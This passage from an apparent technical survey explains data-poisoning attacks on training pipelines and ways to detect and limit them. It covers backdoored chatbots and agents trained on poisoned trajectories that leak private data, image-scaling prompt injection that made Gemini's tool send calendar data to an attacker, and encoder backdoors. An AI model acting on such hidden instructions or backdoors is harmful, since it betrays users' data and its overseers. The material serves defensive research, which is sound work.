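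Criminals can get around rate limits by buying accounts, and Bursztein says the widespread use of these limits has encouraged a black market in accounts and internet addresses. Limits also do little against someone who controls a million hijacked accounts, since each account needs to submit only one report.

Limiting how much each user can contribute also discards honest work. PhishTank is a public service where anyone can submit suspected phishing sites and vote on other people's submissions. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, found that a small number of very active users dominated it, which made it especially easy to manipulate. A strict limit would reduce that risk but discard much of those users' work, and PhishTank was already much slower to reach decisions than a commercial source.

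The alternative is a reputation system, which gives more weight to reports from users whose earlier reports proved correct. This preserves the work of reliable volunteers, but honest newcomers' reports count for little, and someone who hijacks an old account gains its good reputation. An attacker can also build a reputation by reporting honestly for months, which per-day limits don't catch.

### Reports from security software

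Installed software often sends its maker telemetry, which is data about the software's operation. An attacker can influence this data without having an account. Engineers at the security company Kaspersky tested this on their own mail filter and described the results in *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on the company's research site, Securelist. Their model, DeepQuarantine, reads only a message's technical headers and decides whether to hold the message for a later check. It trains on headers from customers who have agreed to share them. The labels are the verdicts of Kaspersky's main spam engine, which also examines the message body.

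The simulated attacker wanted DeepQuarantine to hold all mail from a rival company. The poisoned records imitated spam with headers like the rival's and text that was obviously advertising or fraud. The spam engine would label such messages correctly, but DeepQuarantine would learn to associate the rival's headers with spam.

This attack worked once poison exceeded 5% of the training data. With 100 million training messages, that is more than five million poisoned messages, which the engineers thought their monitoring would probably detect. For a backdoor, 0.1% was enough. The engineers used the new model's release date as the trigger, because some mail programs write the time into each message's identifier.

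Neither attack noticeably changed the model's standard accuracy scores, which came from test data with the same proportion of poisoned records. When the engineers moved the trigger date a year ahead, no pre-release test detected anything. They added the poisoned records directly to their data, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have got through in practice. Their first countermeasure was to stop a small group of sources from supplying most of the data. They acknowledged that an attacker could get round this with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sends data from many addresses.

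### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Some chatbot providers use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on replies for preference tuning, a stage of training that makes well-rated replies more likely. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could exploit this to change what a model tells everyone.

A user controls the prompt and the vote but doesn't write the reply, so an attacker who wants a false reply asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one whenever it appears. This works best when the model gives each reply about half the time, because the attacker can't reward a false reply that never appears, and a model that always gives it has little left to learn. When the researchers tried such prompts on OpenAI's GPT-5, it gave the false reply 43% of the time, although they did not train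 GPT-5 on the votes.

The main experiments used 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them poisoned, to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion weights. One false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", existed. The attack raised the rate at which the model chose the false answer in multiple-choice tests from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker had also put the question "What is a wag?" in the prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

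Ordinary votes did not dilute the attack much. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the success rate for false news was still 73%. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

Most of the results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The false claims about animals and finance had no effect in training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even with 40% poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code. After training on the original 2,000 examples, the model wrote programs that skipped a website's security check in 60% of open-ended tests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already write than to teach it a new fact. The attack was also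 much weaker with a second method of preference tuning, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

If a provider counted at most ten votes per account, the attacker would need only 20 accounts to deliver 200 poisoned votes, and the provider would lose votes from its most active users. It could instead ignore votes on replies that repeat text from the prompt. This would block the version of the attack tested here, but also discard honest votes on tasks such as proofreading, where a good reply repeats most of the prompt. Hillel and colleagues did not test either measure.

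### Agents trained on records of their own activity

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks using websites and other software. To train one cheaply, developers have a strong "teacher" agent work through many tasks, then fine-tune a smaller "student" model on the records. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares three threat models, or sets of assumptions about what an attacker can do.

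In the first of three threat models, direct poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the training records. In the second, the attacker publishes a base model with a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean records. In the third, environment poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher model follows them, and the record of its actions becomes training data, so the attacker needs no access to the dataset.

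In each case, the attacker wanted the student to send private information to the attacker's server when a trigger appeared. The researchers used two standard tests: τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, and WebArena, in which agents complete tasks on websites.

| Threat model | Test | Poisoned data | Tasks in which the agent leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning | τ-Bench | 100 records, with about 4,000 clean ones | 97.1% |
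| Direct poisoning | WebArena | 454 records, with about 45,000 clean ones | 99.1% |
| Backdoored base model | τ-Bench | 50% of the base model's fine-tuning data, then clean data | above 90% |
| Backdoored base model | WebArena | 25% of the base model's fine-tuning data, then clean data | 100% |
| Environment poisoning | τ-Bench | 200 of about 4,000 records | 100% |
| Environment poisoning | WebArena | 1,242 of about 54,000 records | 91.7% |

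Direct poisoning had a sharp threshold on τ-Bench. Forty poisoned records had no effect, 80 caused leaks in 1% of tasks, and 100 caused leaks in 97%. The hidden tool calls in *SilentCall* needed at least 750 poisoned records. Success also depended on the trigger. In WebArena, with 5% of the records poisoned, a trigger made of natural text succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random string of similar length.

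The trigger in environment poisoning was the hidden instruction itself, and some agents obey such instructions without any poisoning, so the results need a baseline. Fine-tuning on the poisoned records raised the share of tasks in which the student models obeyed from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to 91.7% on WebArena.

Most of the records were still good examples of the assigned tasks, so the poisoned agents improved at those tasks. On τ-Bench, the student's success rate rose from 23% to 44% after environment poisoning. A release check that measured only task success would have passed the poisoned agent.

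Boisvert and colleagues also screened the records with four guardrail models, which are trained to flag harmful content. On the WebArena data from environment poisoning, the best guardrail flagged 69% of the poisoned records and no clean ones. About 370 poisoned records would have remained, and 225 had been enough to produce some leaks in the direct attack. On τ-Bench, the most sensitive guardrail flagged 21% of the poisoned records and half of the clean ones, largely because customer service conversations contain addresses and card numbers. Removing the flagged records would have left 158 poisoned ones, and 100 had been enough for a nearly perfect direct attack.

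Developers could limit how many records they take from any one website or tool, much as a mail provider limits reports per account. They could also collect records only on sites they control. Either choice would reduce the variety of situations the agent learns from.

### Labels copied between companies

Antivirus companies receive too many files to examine each one by hand, so they look at each other's verdicts. Many use VirusTotal, which scans uploaded files with many companies' products and shares the results. If one respected company mislabels a file, the others can therefore adopt the same wrong label.

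In 2009 a German computer magazine asked Kaspersky to flag a harmless file as malicious and then uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky repeated the experiment for a press event in January 2010, according to Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files.

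Kaspersky accepted that some of these detections probably came from other companies' general rules for spotting suspicious files, not from copying. Its competitor ESET, in WeLiveSecurity's *kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), added that several companies had flagged only one or two files. But staff from both companies then called the spread of false detections a major issue in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*. The Russian company Dr.Web told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar test with two slightly modified clean files. Seven products flagged them at first, and about half of all products did a week later, although Dr.Web had never flagged them.

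In 2015 two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had secretly doctored files to make its rivals' products block harmless software. Kaspersky strongly denied this and said it had been a victim of the same trick in November 2012. The Reuters report, republished by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, also contains evidence that somebody was doctoring files. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer software because it resembled a copy into which someone had inserted malicious code. Microsoft later found thousands of altered files. Nobody has publicly identified the culprits, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case.

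The usual protection against a bad label is to require several labellers to agree, which works only if they decide independently. Suppose three scanners each wrongly flag 2% of harmless files. If their errors are independent, all three will flag only 0.0008% of harmless files (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02). If two of them copy the third, all three will flag 2%. Independence takes a lot of work because every company has to analyse every file itself. KrebsOnSecurity quotes Dr.Web's chief executive as saying that this requires a large internal system of people, machines and databases.

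Another protection is to wait before training on new labels. WeLiveSecurity points out that a company may withdraw a false detection after an analyst examines the file, so a pipeline that waited a week could use the corrected label. However, waiting also leaves an older model in use. The click-prediction system that lost 0.05 percentage points of its advantage per day would lose about 0.35 points over a week's delay. Waiting also helps only if someone is checking the labels in the meantime; in the magazine's experiment, agreement on the wrong answer increased over a period of months.

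### Correct labels on crafted files

An attacker can also exploit accurate labels. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues studied security companies that train on files submitted by the public. Their simulated attacker submits harmless programs, all altered to contain the same unusual combination of features. Antivirus engines correctly label the programs harmless, and the new classifier learns to treat the combination as a sign of safety. The attacker then adds the combination to malware.

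The researchers tested this on EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs in its training set. In the strongest version, the attacker could set any of the 2,351 features to any value already found in harmless files. The attacker used a trigger of eight features and poisoned 6,000 programs, or 1% of the training set. A standard classifier trained on this data recognised less than 3% of the marked malware that a clean model had caught, while its false alarm rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points.

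Real programs are harder to alter without breaking them. Severi and colleagues found 17 features that they could change reliably. When they changed only those, the same classifier still caught between 56% and 83% of the marked malware, depending on how they chose the trigger. Security companies also train on tens to hundreds of millions of files, so poisoning 1% of a commercial system's data would take at least 100,000 submissions. A limit per submitter would make that harder, as it does for spam reports. However, the companies rely on public submissions because harmless software is so varied, and a strict limit would exclude some of that variety.

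Checking whether antivirus engines agree doesn't expose the poisoned files, because the engines all label them correctly. A program that searched for unusual files removed all 6,000 poisoned ones in the most effective 17-feature attack, along with about 11,500 unpoisoned ones. When the researchers chose a trigger that resembled common harmless files, the same search removed only 204 poisoned files and almost 9,000 unpoisoned ones. However, the classifier still caught 83% of the malware with that trigger, so an attacker has to give up some effectiveness for concealment.

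### Labels made by models

In semi-supervised learning, people label a few examples and the model guesses labels for the rest during training, learning from each guess once it is confident enough. This allows training on large amounts of data that nobody has checked. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker who adds only unlabelled pictures can decide what label the model gives to a chosen picture.

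The attacker starts with a picture that already has the desired label and adds a series of blends between it and the target:

blend = (1 − α) × labelled picture + α × target picture

As α goes from 0 to 1, each blend looks slightly more like the target. The model correctly labels the first one, gives the same label to the next because the two are so similar, and continues along the series until it mislabels the target.

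On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, an attacker can poison 0.1% of the unlabelled data by adding about 50 pictures. The attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts at this level against FixMatch, the most accurate training method tested. Across all the main methods and datasets, the success rate was 67% with 0.1% poisoned and 91% with 0.5%. Attackers who didn't know any of the labelled pictures needed more poison and succeeded about half the time with 1%. The attack was more effective when training started from weights the attacker knew, which could happen in a pipeline that warm-starts from a public model.

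More accurate training methods were more vulnerable, probably because they learn more from unlabelled data. Adding more human labels sometimes helped. With the MixMatch method, increasing the number of labelled pictures from 40 to 4,000 cut the attack's success from five in eight attempts to one in eight, but with FixMatch it stayed at seven in eight. Reviewing every unlabelled picture would be more thorough, but Carlini notes that it would remove the reason for using unlabelled data.

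Developers also train language models on text written by other models, and reviewing this text may not help at all. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although there was no mention of cats in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a smaller open model.

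The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Its experiments used open models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. If the explanation is right, developers could avoid the problem by training all of the weights, which takes more computing power. Otherwise they would have to examine the teacher model, since a reviewer would find only numbers in the training data.

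## Feature extraction and preprocessing

Preprocessing, which turns a raw record into a model's input, can also hide poisoned data from reviewers. People and automatic checks usually examine the record as it arrived, before the pipeline resizes, rescales or summarises it for training. A record that is harmless on arrival can therefore become harmful after it has been checked, and the model is trained only on the processed version.

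### Pictures that change when they shrink

Many image classifiers accept only one image size. VGG19, which is widely used, takes 224 × 224 pixels, so a pipeline has to shrink larger images first. The fastest methods skip most of the original pixels. Nearest-neighbour scaling, for example, copies one pixel for each output pixel, so it reads one pixel in 16 when shrinking an image from 896 × 896 to 224 × 224.

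An attacker who knows which pixels the software reads when it shrinks an image can change only those. A person looking at the full-size picture mostly sees the unchanged pixels, while the model receives the changed ones. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen et al., 2019) introduced this image-scaling attack. The paper's program looks for the smallest change to one picture that makes its shrunken version match another, so that a picture of a sheep becomes a picture of a wolf when shrunk.

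Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out when the attack is possible:

share of pixels read ≤ (kernel width / scaling ratio)²

The kernel width is the number of neighbouring pixels, counted horizontally or vertically, that the software combines into one output pixel. The scaling ratio is how many times shorter each side of the picture becomes. Bilinear scaling, a common default, has a kernel width of 2 in the libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow. At a ratio of 8, it reads at most (2/8)² = 6.25% of the picture. The attacker can reduce this share by submitting a larger picture. When Quiring and colleagues showed attack pictures to 36 people, most of those made for these two libraries went unnoticed at ratios above 5.

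Xiao and colleagues found that the default scaling methods in three popular machine learning frameworks were vulnerable. They also hid a sheep in each of 935 pictures of other things and sent the pictures to commercial image recognition services. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every picture as a sheep or a goat. Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with confidence above 0.9. The services did not reveal how they scaled pictures, but the researchers could work it out with about 150 test images.

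The attacks in those tests fooled models that had already been trained. The paper also describes an attack on training data, in which an image looks like a sheep and is labeled "sheep" but becomes an image of a wolf when the pipeline shrinks it. A reviewer would approve the label, and the model would learn to label wolves as sheep. Xiao and colleagues had no evidence that anyone had carried out this attack.

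In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) tested two kinds of hidden poison on a model that takes 32 × 32 pixel images, enlarging its training images to 256 × 256 to leave room for the attack. The first was a backdoor triggered by a black square. With 5% of the training images changed, it worked almost every time, and hiding the square did not affect its success. However, this attack also changes the images' labels, so a reviewer could still notice a ship labelled "cat".

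The second kind of poisoning keeps the correct labels. The attacker blends a faint copy of one particular dog into many pictures of cats, and the model learns to call that dog a cat. A reviewer could see the dog in the blended pictures, but the scaling attack hid it until the pictures were shrunk, and made the poison only slightly less effective.

Quiring and Rieck also tried to detect the changes by shrinking each picture, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. Comparing brightness levels detected 94.5% of the blended pictures, with false alarms on 1% of clean ones. This method was much less effective when the attacker matched the brightness levels, and it could not reliably detect the black squares, which were too small to affect the overall comparison.

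### Filters that read every pixel

Prevention is more reliable. Area scaling averages all the pixels in each block, so at a ratio of 4, changing one pixel from black to white raises its block's average by only 16 brightness levels out of 255. Attacks that Quiring and colleagues designed specifically for area scaling always produced the intended small picture, but they overwrote so much of the large one that the hidden image was visible every time. Most scaling methods in Pillow, another common library, give similar protection because their kernels widen as the scaling ratio grows, but its nearest-neighbour method does not.

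A team that must keep a vulnerable scaling method can put a median filter in front of it. The filter replaces each pixel that the method would read with the median of the pixels around it, excluding any others that the method would read. An attacker can control that median only by changing about half of the surrounding pixels, which ruins the visible picture. The filter stopped every standard attack in the tests and restored the original classification in at least 99.6% of cases. It is slower than simple scaling but almost ten times faster than running VGG19 on the picture.

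These repairs were available in 2020, but systems in use were still vulnerable five years later. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes the security company's successful attacks on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, an AI agent. The images contained hidden text with instructions for the model. In one demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini's command-line tool, which then sent the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool's settings let it do this without asking. *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 87–91% for similar attacks on models that read both pictures and text.

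None of these attacks changed a model's training, but they could through environment poisoning, if the record of an agent obeying the hidden text became training data. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or showing users the image that the model receives. Reviewers of training data could similarly look at the shrunken copies.

A newer variant of the image-scaling attack works even when the scaling method reads every pixel. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes generated scenes with heavy texture, such as dense foliage, in which words are built into the overall pattern. Fine detail obscures the words at full size, but shrinking the image averages that detail away. In 58.75% of cases, models missed the hidden text at 512 × 512 pixels but read it at 64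 × 64. At 224 × 224, the rate was only 6.85%. In a separate test of defences, area scaling and a median filter each reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 67%. Comparing the text found at several sizes worked better, cutting the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of 70 clean pictures, but it requires examining ten versions of every picture.

### One record that rescales the rest

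Pipelines also rescale numbers, so that a feature measured in thousands doesn't swamp one measured in fractions. A common method is min-max scaling:

x' = (x − min) / (max − min)

The pipeline computes the minimum and maximum from the training data, so one record can change how all the others are scaled. Suppose the spam filter counts the links in each message, and ordinary counts run from 0 to 100. A message with 50 links gets a scaled value of 0.5. If someone then sends a message with 10,000 links, the maximum becomes 10,000, the message with 50 links gets 0.005, and every ordinary message falls between 0 and 0.01. The other 6,999,999 raw messages in the window have not changed, so comparing them with copies made on arrival would find no differences.

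The damage depends on the model. A decision tree, which compares values with thresholds, is largely unaffected because the order of the values stays the same. A model that multiplies each feature by a weight would need a weight 100 times larger for the link count to have the same effect. Many training methods penalise large weights, so links would have less influence on the new filter's decisions. With a seven-day window, a spammer could keep the maximum at 10,000 by sending one such message a week.

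A different fault occurs if the mail servers keep using the old maximum of 100. The new model then receives the link count of a live message with 50 links as 0.5, although the same count was scaled to 0.005 in training. The release gate can catch this only if it prepares its test messages the same way the mail servers do.

Scaling by the median and quartiles is much harder to manipulate:

x' = (x − median) / (upper quartile − lower quartile)

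A quarter of the values lie below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper one. If ordinary link counts are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the median is 50 and the quartiles are 25 and 75. If 1% of all messages had 10,000 links, the median and the gap between the quartiles would each rise only from 50 to about 50.5. An attacker would need to control about a quarter of the records to move a quartile at will, and about half to move the median at will.

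This method still gives a message with 10,000 links a value of about 199. A single value that large can distort training, so the pipeline should also cap extreme values. The method also fails for features that are usually zero. If more than three quarters of messages have no links, both quartiles are zero and the formula divides by zero.

Capping feature values at a fixed limit restricts how much a poisoned sample can influence training. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) studied a detector of malicious PDF files that counts keywords in each file. They capped every count at 20 and divided by 20, because without a cap an attacker could add any number of keywords and influence the training at will. An attacker can't move a limit that engineers chose in advance, but the engineers have to revise it when legitimate data changes.

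### Poison that changes which features count

The PDF study was mainly about feature selection, in which the pipeline keeps the most useful features and drops the rest. One method, LASSO, gives each feature a weight and penalises the total size of the weights. This pushes many weights to zero, and the pipeline drops the features with zero weights. An attacker can add records that make a useful feature look worthless or a useless one look important.

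Xiao, Biggio and colleagues trained on 300 files with 114 possible features and tested on 5,000 others. When poison made up less than 5% of the training set, or fewer than 16 files, the features LASSO chose were no more similar to the ones it chose without poison than a random selection would be. At 20% poison, the detector's error rate rose from 2% to 20%. Attackers who had only a similar set of files did about as well as those who had the real training data. Ridge regression, which spreads weight across more features, was somewhat more resistant to the poison.

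These numbers come from a training set of only 300 files, so they don't indicate how much poison a filter trained on seven million messages could withstand. But they are a reason to compare the features the spam filter selects from one night to the next. Consecutive nights' training windows share six of their seven days, so the list should change little. An engineer could investigate any large change, although LASSO also switches between closely related features on clean data.

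### Backdoors in borrowed encoders

Many teams extract features from pictures with a downloaded encoder, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing it, and train a small classifier on those numbers. The encoder's maker has usually trained it on millions of pictures, so these teams need few labelled examples of their own, but they have to trust the encoder.

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed that a malicious supplier could alter an image encoder so that any picture with a trigger, such as a white square in the corner, produces nearly the same features as a photograph of a truck. The supplier can also train the encoder to leave the features of ordinary pictures almost unchanged. A classifier built on this encoder learns to label truck features as "truck", even when its training data is clean and correctly labelled, and so it labels any picture with the white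 square as a truck.

In that test the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a clean encoder. One altered encoder could also carry backdoors for three tasks at once, with different triggers and success rates between 93% and 100%. The classifiers' accuracy on clean pictures mostly stayed within one percentage point of normal. The method also worked when the researchers altered their own copies of encoders released by Google and OpenAI.

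The attack depends on the classifier recognising the attacker's reference photograph. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks, and two of them gave success rates below 12% because the classifier misclassified them. Using all three together brought the rate back to 99%, so an attacker can avoid this problem by using several photographs.

Retraining only the classifier each night gives no protection, because each new version learns from the same altered features. Checking the classifier may not help either, since Neural Cleanse, a program that searches a classifier for possible triggers, missed the backdoor in all three cases tested. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) therefore recommends scanning the encoders themselves.

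Later attacks don't need a malicious supplier. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) lists several that poison the pictures an encoder learns from, which an outsider could do through the public web. It also describes a shift towards triggers that are harder to see. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that models which answer questions about pictures now rely on these encoders, and proposes checking each incoming picture for a trigger. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor that becomes active when a team fine-tunes the encoder, so a team that fine-tunes should test the encoder both at download and after fine-tuning.

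### One feature store, many models

A feature store can spread a bad value to every model that reads it, much as an encoder can. Suppose the store holds the share of each sender's mail that customers have reported, and the spam filter, a phishing detector and a model that limits each sender's delivery rate all use that figure.

Customers have reported 400 of one sender's 1,000 messages, or 40%. The sender then sends 9,000 harmless messages to accounts it controls, which never report them. The reported share drops to 4%, and all three models start to rate the sender as trustworthy. The store has recorded every message and click correctly, so checking its arithmetic finds no error. Someone with stolen credentials for the store could get the same result by editing one number.

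Training and live use read the same values from the feature store, so a bad value appears in both and engineers can't find it by comparing them.

Separate calculations also make tampering hard to see because some of their values always differ. The training job might read last night's figures while the mail servers read figures updated a minute ago. If engineers are used to gaps of five percentage points, an attacker can change a sender's share by four points without attracting attention. An attacker who changes only the live values leaves the training data, the model and its test scores untouched, so an audit limited to those would find nothing.

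To find such changes, the provider has to record the features the live model received and compare them with the training features for the same messages. The store also has to keep old values with their dates. If it keeps only the latest share for each sender, an investigator can't tell which values last Tuesday's filter was trained on.

### What to log

An auditor can check a transformation by repeating it, which requires a record of everything that went into it and what came out.

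| Item to log | Contents for the spam filter | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | The message as it arrived, and the sender's history at that time | Run the transformation again |
| Transformation version | The version of the code, its libraries and settings, and any encoder | Use the same software, and find every model that relied on a faulty version |
| Fitted statistics | Minimums, maximums, medians and the list of selected features | Notice sudden changes between runs |
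| Output | The features used in training and those the live model received | Compare them with the repeated result and with each other |

The preprocessing version recorded in the log has to identify the library as well as the scaling method. An entry of "bilinear scaling" isn't enough to determine whether an image was vulnerable to attack, because OpenCV's bilinear method skips pixels when it shrinks an image by a large factor and Pillow's does not.

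If the repeated result differs from the logged output, someone may have changed the features or the code after the raw data arrived. The comparison needs some tolerance because processors may round numbers differently. An exact match shows only that the pipeline did what its code specifies. A picture with a hidden wolf would produce the same wolf each time, and the message with 10,000 links would produce the same maximum. The auditor has to find these by looking at the outputs and statistics. The message, for example, would raise the logged maximum from 100 one night to 10,000 the next.

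Keeping every output can take a lot of storage. A million uncompressed pictures of 224 × 224 pixels take about 150 gigabytes. A team could instead keep the fitted statistics from every run, which take up little space, and full outputs for only a random sample of records. The sample would probably miss a few poisoned pictures among millions, but the team can recreate any other output later if it still has the raw input and the exact software. The logs also need protection, such as digital signatures, because an attacker who can edit the features may be able to edit the logs too.

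## How poison builds up, persists and fades across retraining

Most of the experiments described so far trained a model once. A pipeline that retrains every night gives an attacker a new chance each time, and it may reuse something from the previous model to build the next one.

### How a rolling window fills and empties

Suppose a spammer gets 1,000 poisoned messages a day into the spam filter's training data for ten days and then stops. The table shows the effect on the seven-day window of seven million messages.

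| Night | Poisoned messages in the window | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.014% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.057% |
| 7 to 10 | 7,000 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 4,000 | 0.057% |
| 17 | 0 | 0% |

The poisoned share of the window stops rising at 0.1% because only 0.1% of each day's mail is poisoned. Repeating the attack raises the number of poisoned messages in the window from 1,000 to 7,000, and in the language-model experiments that number mattered much more than the share. Once the attack ends, the window loses 1,000 poisoned messages a night and is clean after seven days.

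With a seven-day training window, ten days of poisoned messages affect 16 nightly models. The first poisoned messages enter the window on night 1 and the last are still in it on night 16. The number of affected models is the length of the attack plus the length of the window, minus one.

The attacker could also send 7,000 messages in a single day, and the window would hold all of them for seven nights. But they would make up 0.7% of that day's mail, which a monitor is more likely to detect than the slower attack's 0.1%. If the provider counted at most five reports per account per day, the burst would require 1,400 accounts, compared with 200 for the slower attack.

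A longer training window accumulates more poisoned data and keeps it for longer. If the spam filter trained on the last 30 days of mail, the same window length that Meta uses for its model for predicting job speeds, an attack at the same daily rate would build up to 30,000 messages over a month. Those messages would take another month to clear after the attack stopped.

### What a warm start carries over

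With a warm start, old messages still drop out of the training data, but their effect on the weights can remain. As a rough illustration, suppose the provider switches to updating the previous night's weights on the newest day of mail. Each day's poison shifts the filter's decisions by one unit, and each night's training undoes 20% of the accumulated shift. Under a daily attack, the shift levels off at five units, because training then undoes one unit a night and the attacker adds one. Seven clean nights after the attack ends, about 21% of the shift remains (0.8⁷), which is roughly the effect of one day's poison. A filter trained from scratch would be clean by then.

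Real models don't forget at a constant rate, and how quickly poison fades depends on how they are updated. Netflix's daily updates include older data, which could reintroduce old poison. Its occasional full retraining would remove any effect of the poison left in the weights, if the poison was no longer in the training data.

### Attacks that move the boundary a little at a time

Some teams use the current model to filter the next model's training data, removing whatever it flags as abnormal. An attacker can get around this filter with data that is only slightly abnormal. The current model accepts the data, the next model learns to treat it as normal, and that model then accepts slightly more extreme data.

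*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this kind of attack on a detector for internet providers. The detector measures traffic across the provider's network to find denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns, in this case four, that account for most of the variation in the measurements. It subtracts these patterns from each new measurement and raises an alarm if too much is left over. Each week it retrains on the previous week's measurements, excluding any that raised an alarm.

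The attacker controls one entry point to the network and sends junk traffic along the route they plan to flood. If the junk traffic varies widely enough, PCA treats large swings on that route as a normal pattern. In the slow version, which the paper calls Boiling Frog, the attacker starts with a little junk traffic and sends more each week.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) measured the effect with data from Abilene, a research network with 12 entry points. On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. One week of junk traffic that raised the average volume along the route by 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% rise brought it to 24%. When the attacker raised the volume more slowly, by 5% a week, they had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks.

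Three such rises compound to about 16%, so some of that effect comes from the extra junk traffic rather than the slow pace. But the 2009 paper reports that the slow attack can cause the same miss rate as the faster ones with far less junk traffic.

Giving the detector more than four patterns did not help, but changing its statistic did. Ordinary PCA maximizes variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. The replacement measures spread by the median distance from the median, and it also sets the alarm threshold differently. Poisoning had little effect on it, and it worked about as well as the original when there was no attack.

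### A water plant that learns from its quiet days

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) tests the gradual approach on a detector for a water treatment plant. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses recent sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them. Unfamiliar readings produce larger reconstruction errors, and the detector raises an alarm when the error stays above a threshold. The researchers retrained the detector repeatedly, using only readings that had raised no alarm.

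The attacker controls one sensor and wants, for example, to report a low water level when the tank is full, so that the plant keeps pumping until the tank overflows. Doing this straight away would set off the alarm, so the attacker first shifts normal readings part of the way towards the planned false ones. If the shifted readings would raise an alarm, the attacker makes a smaller shift. Otherwise, the detector learns from them, and the next shift starts from there.

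The data came from a scaled-down plant in Singapore, where 51 sensor and actuator values were recorded every second. Kravchik and colleagues simulated seven attacks by altering recordings of normal operation. When the detector examined two consecutive readings at a time, all seven attacks succeeded, after one to 11 poisoned stretches of data. When it examined 30, six succeeded, after five to 39 stretches. Three of the seven attacks, including the one that failed, were tested against an alarm threshold half as high as that used for the other four.

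Lowering the threshold stopped some attacks and increased the amount of poison the others needed. On this dataset, the threshold could go down to a quarter of its default value without causing false alarms. Examining longer sequences also helped, but it slightly reduced the detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.

A third measure was to run two detectors together, one with short sequences and one with long. In a test on artificial signals, an attacker needed eight poisoned stretches to defeat the short-sequence detector alone, five to defeat the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 to defeat both at once.

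Many attacks on artificial signals needed several times as much poison as original training data, even though the attackers knew the detector's weights and its retraining schedule. Injecting that much poison takes a long time, which gives operators more time to notice the attack. The plant's normal behaviour may also change enough in the meantime to make the attack fail.

In both studies, the pipeline judges new data by a recent model, which doesn't measure how far the boundary has moved in total. Suppose the mail provider raises an alert when any word's weight in the spam filter changes by more than 5% overnight. An attacker who raises one weight by 2% a night never triggers an alert, but after 30 nights the weight has grown by 81% (1.02³⁰ = 1.81). Comparing each new filter with one from a month earlier would reveal the change, but it would also pick up ordinary drift, so an engineer would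 have to work out which had caused the difference.

### Preparing a model for one bad batch

A gradual attack usually has gradual effects, which gives engineers some chance of noticing it. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an exception, aimed at systems that keep updating a model from a live stream of data. The attacker first sends batches that have little visible effect but make the model unusually sensitive to one later batch. When that batch arrives, a single update ruins the model before a monitor can intervene.

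An approximation for small updates shows how this is possible:

change in test loss ≈ −η × (test gradient · batch gradient)

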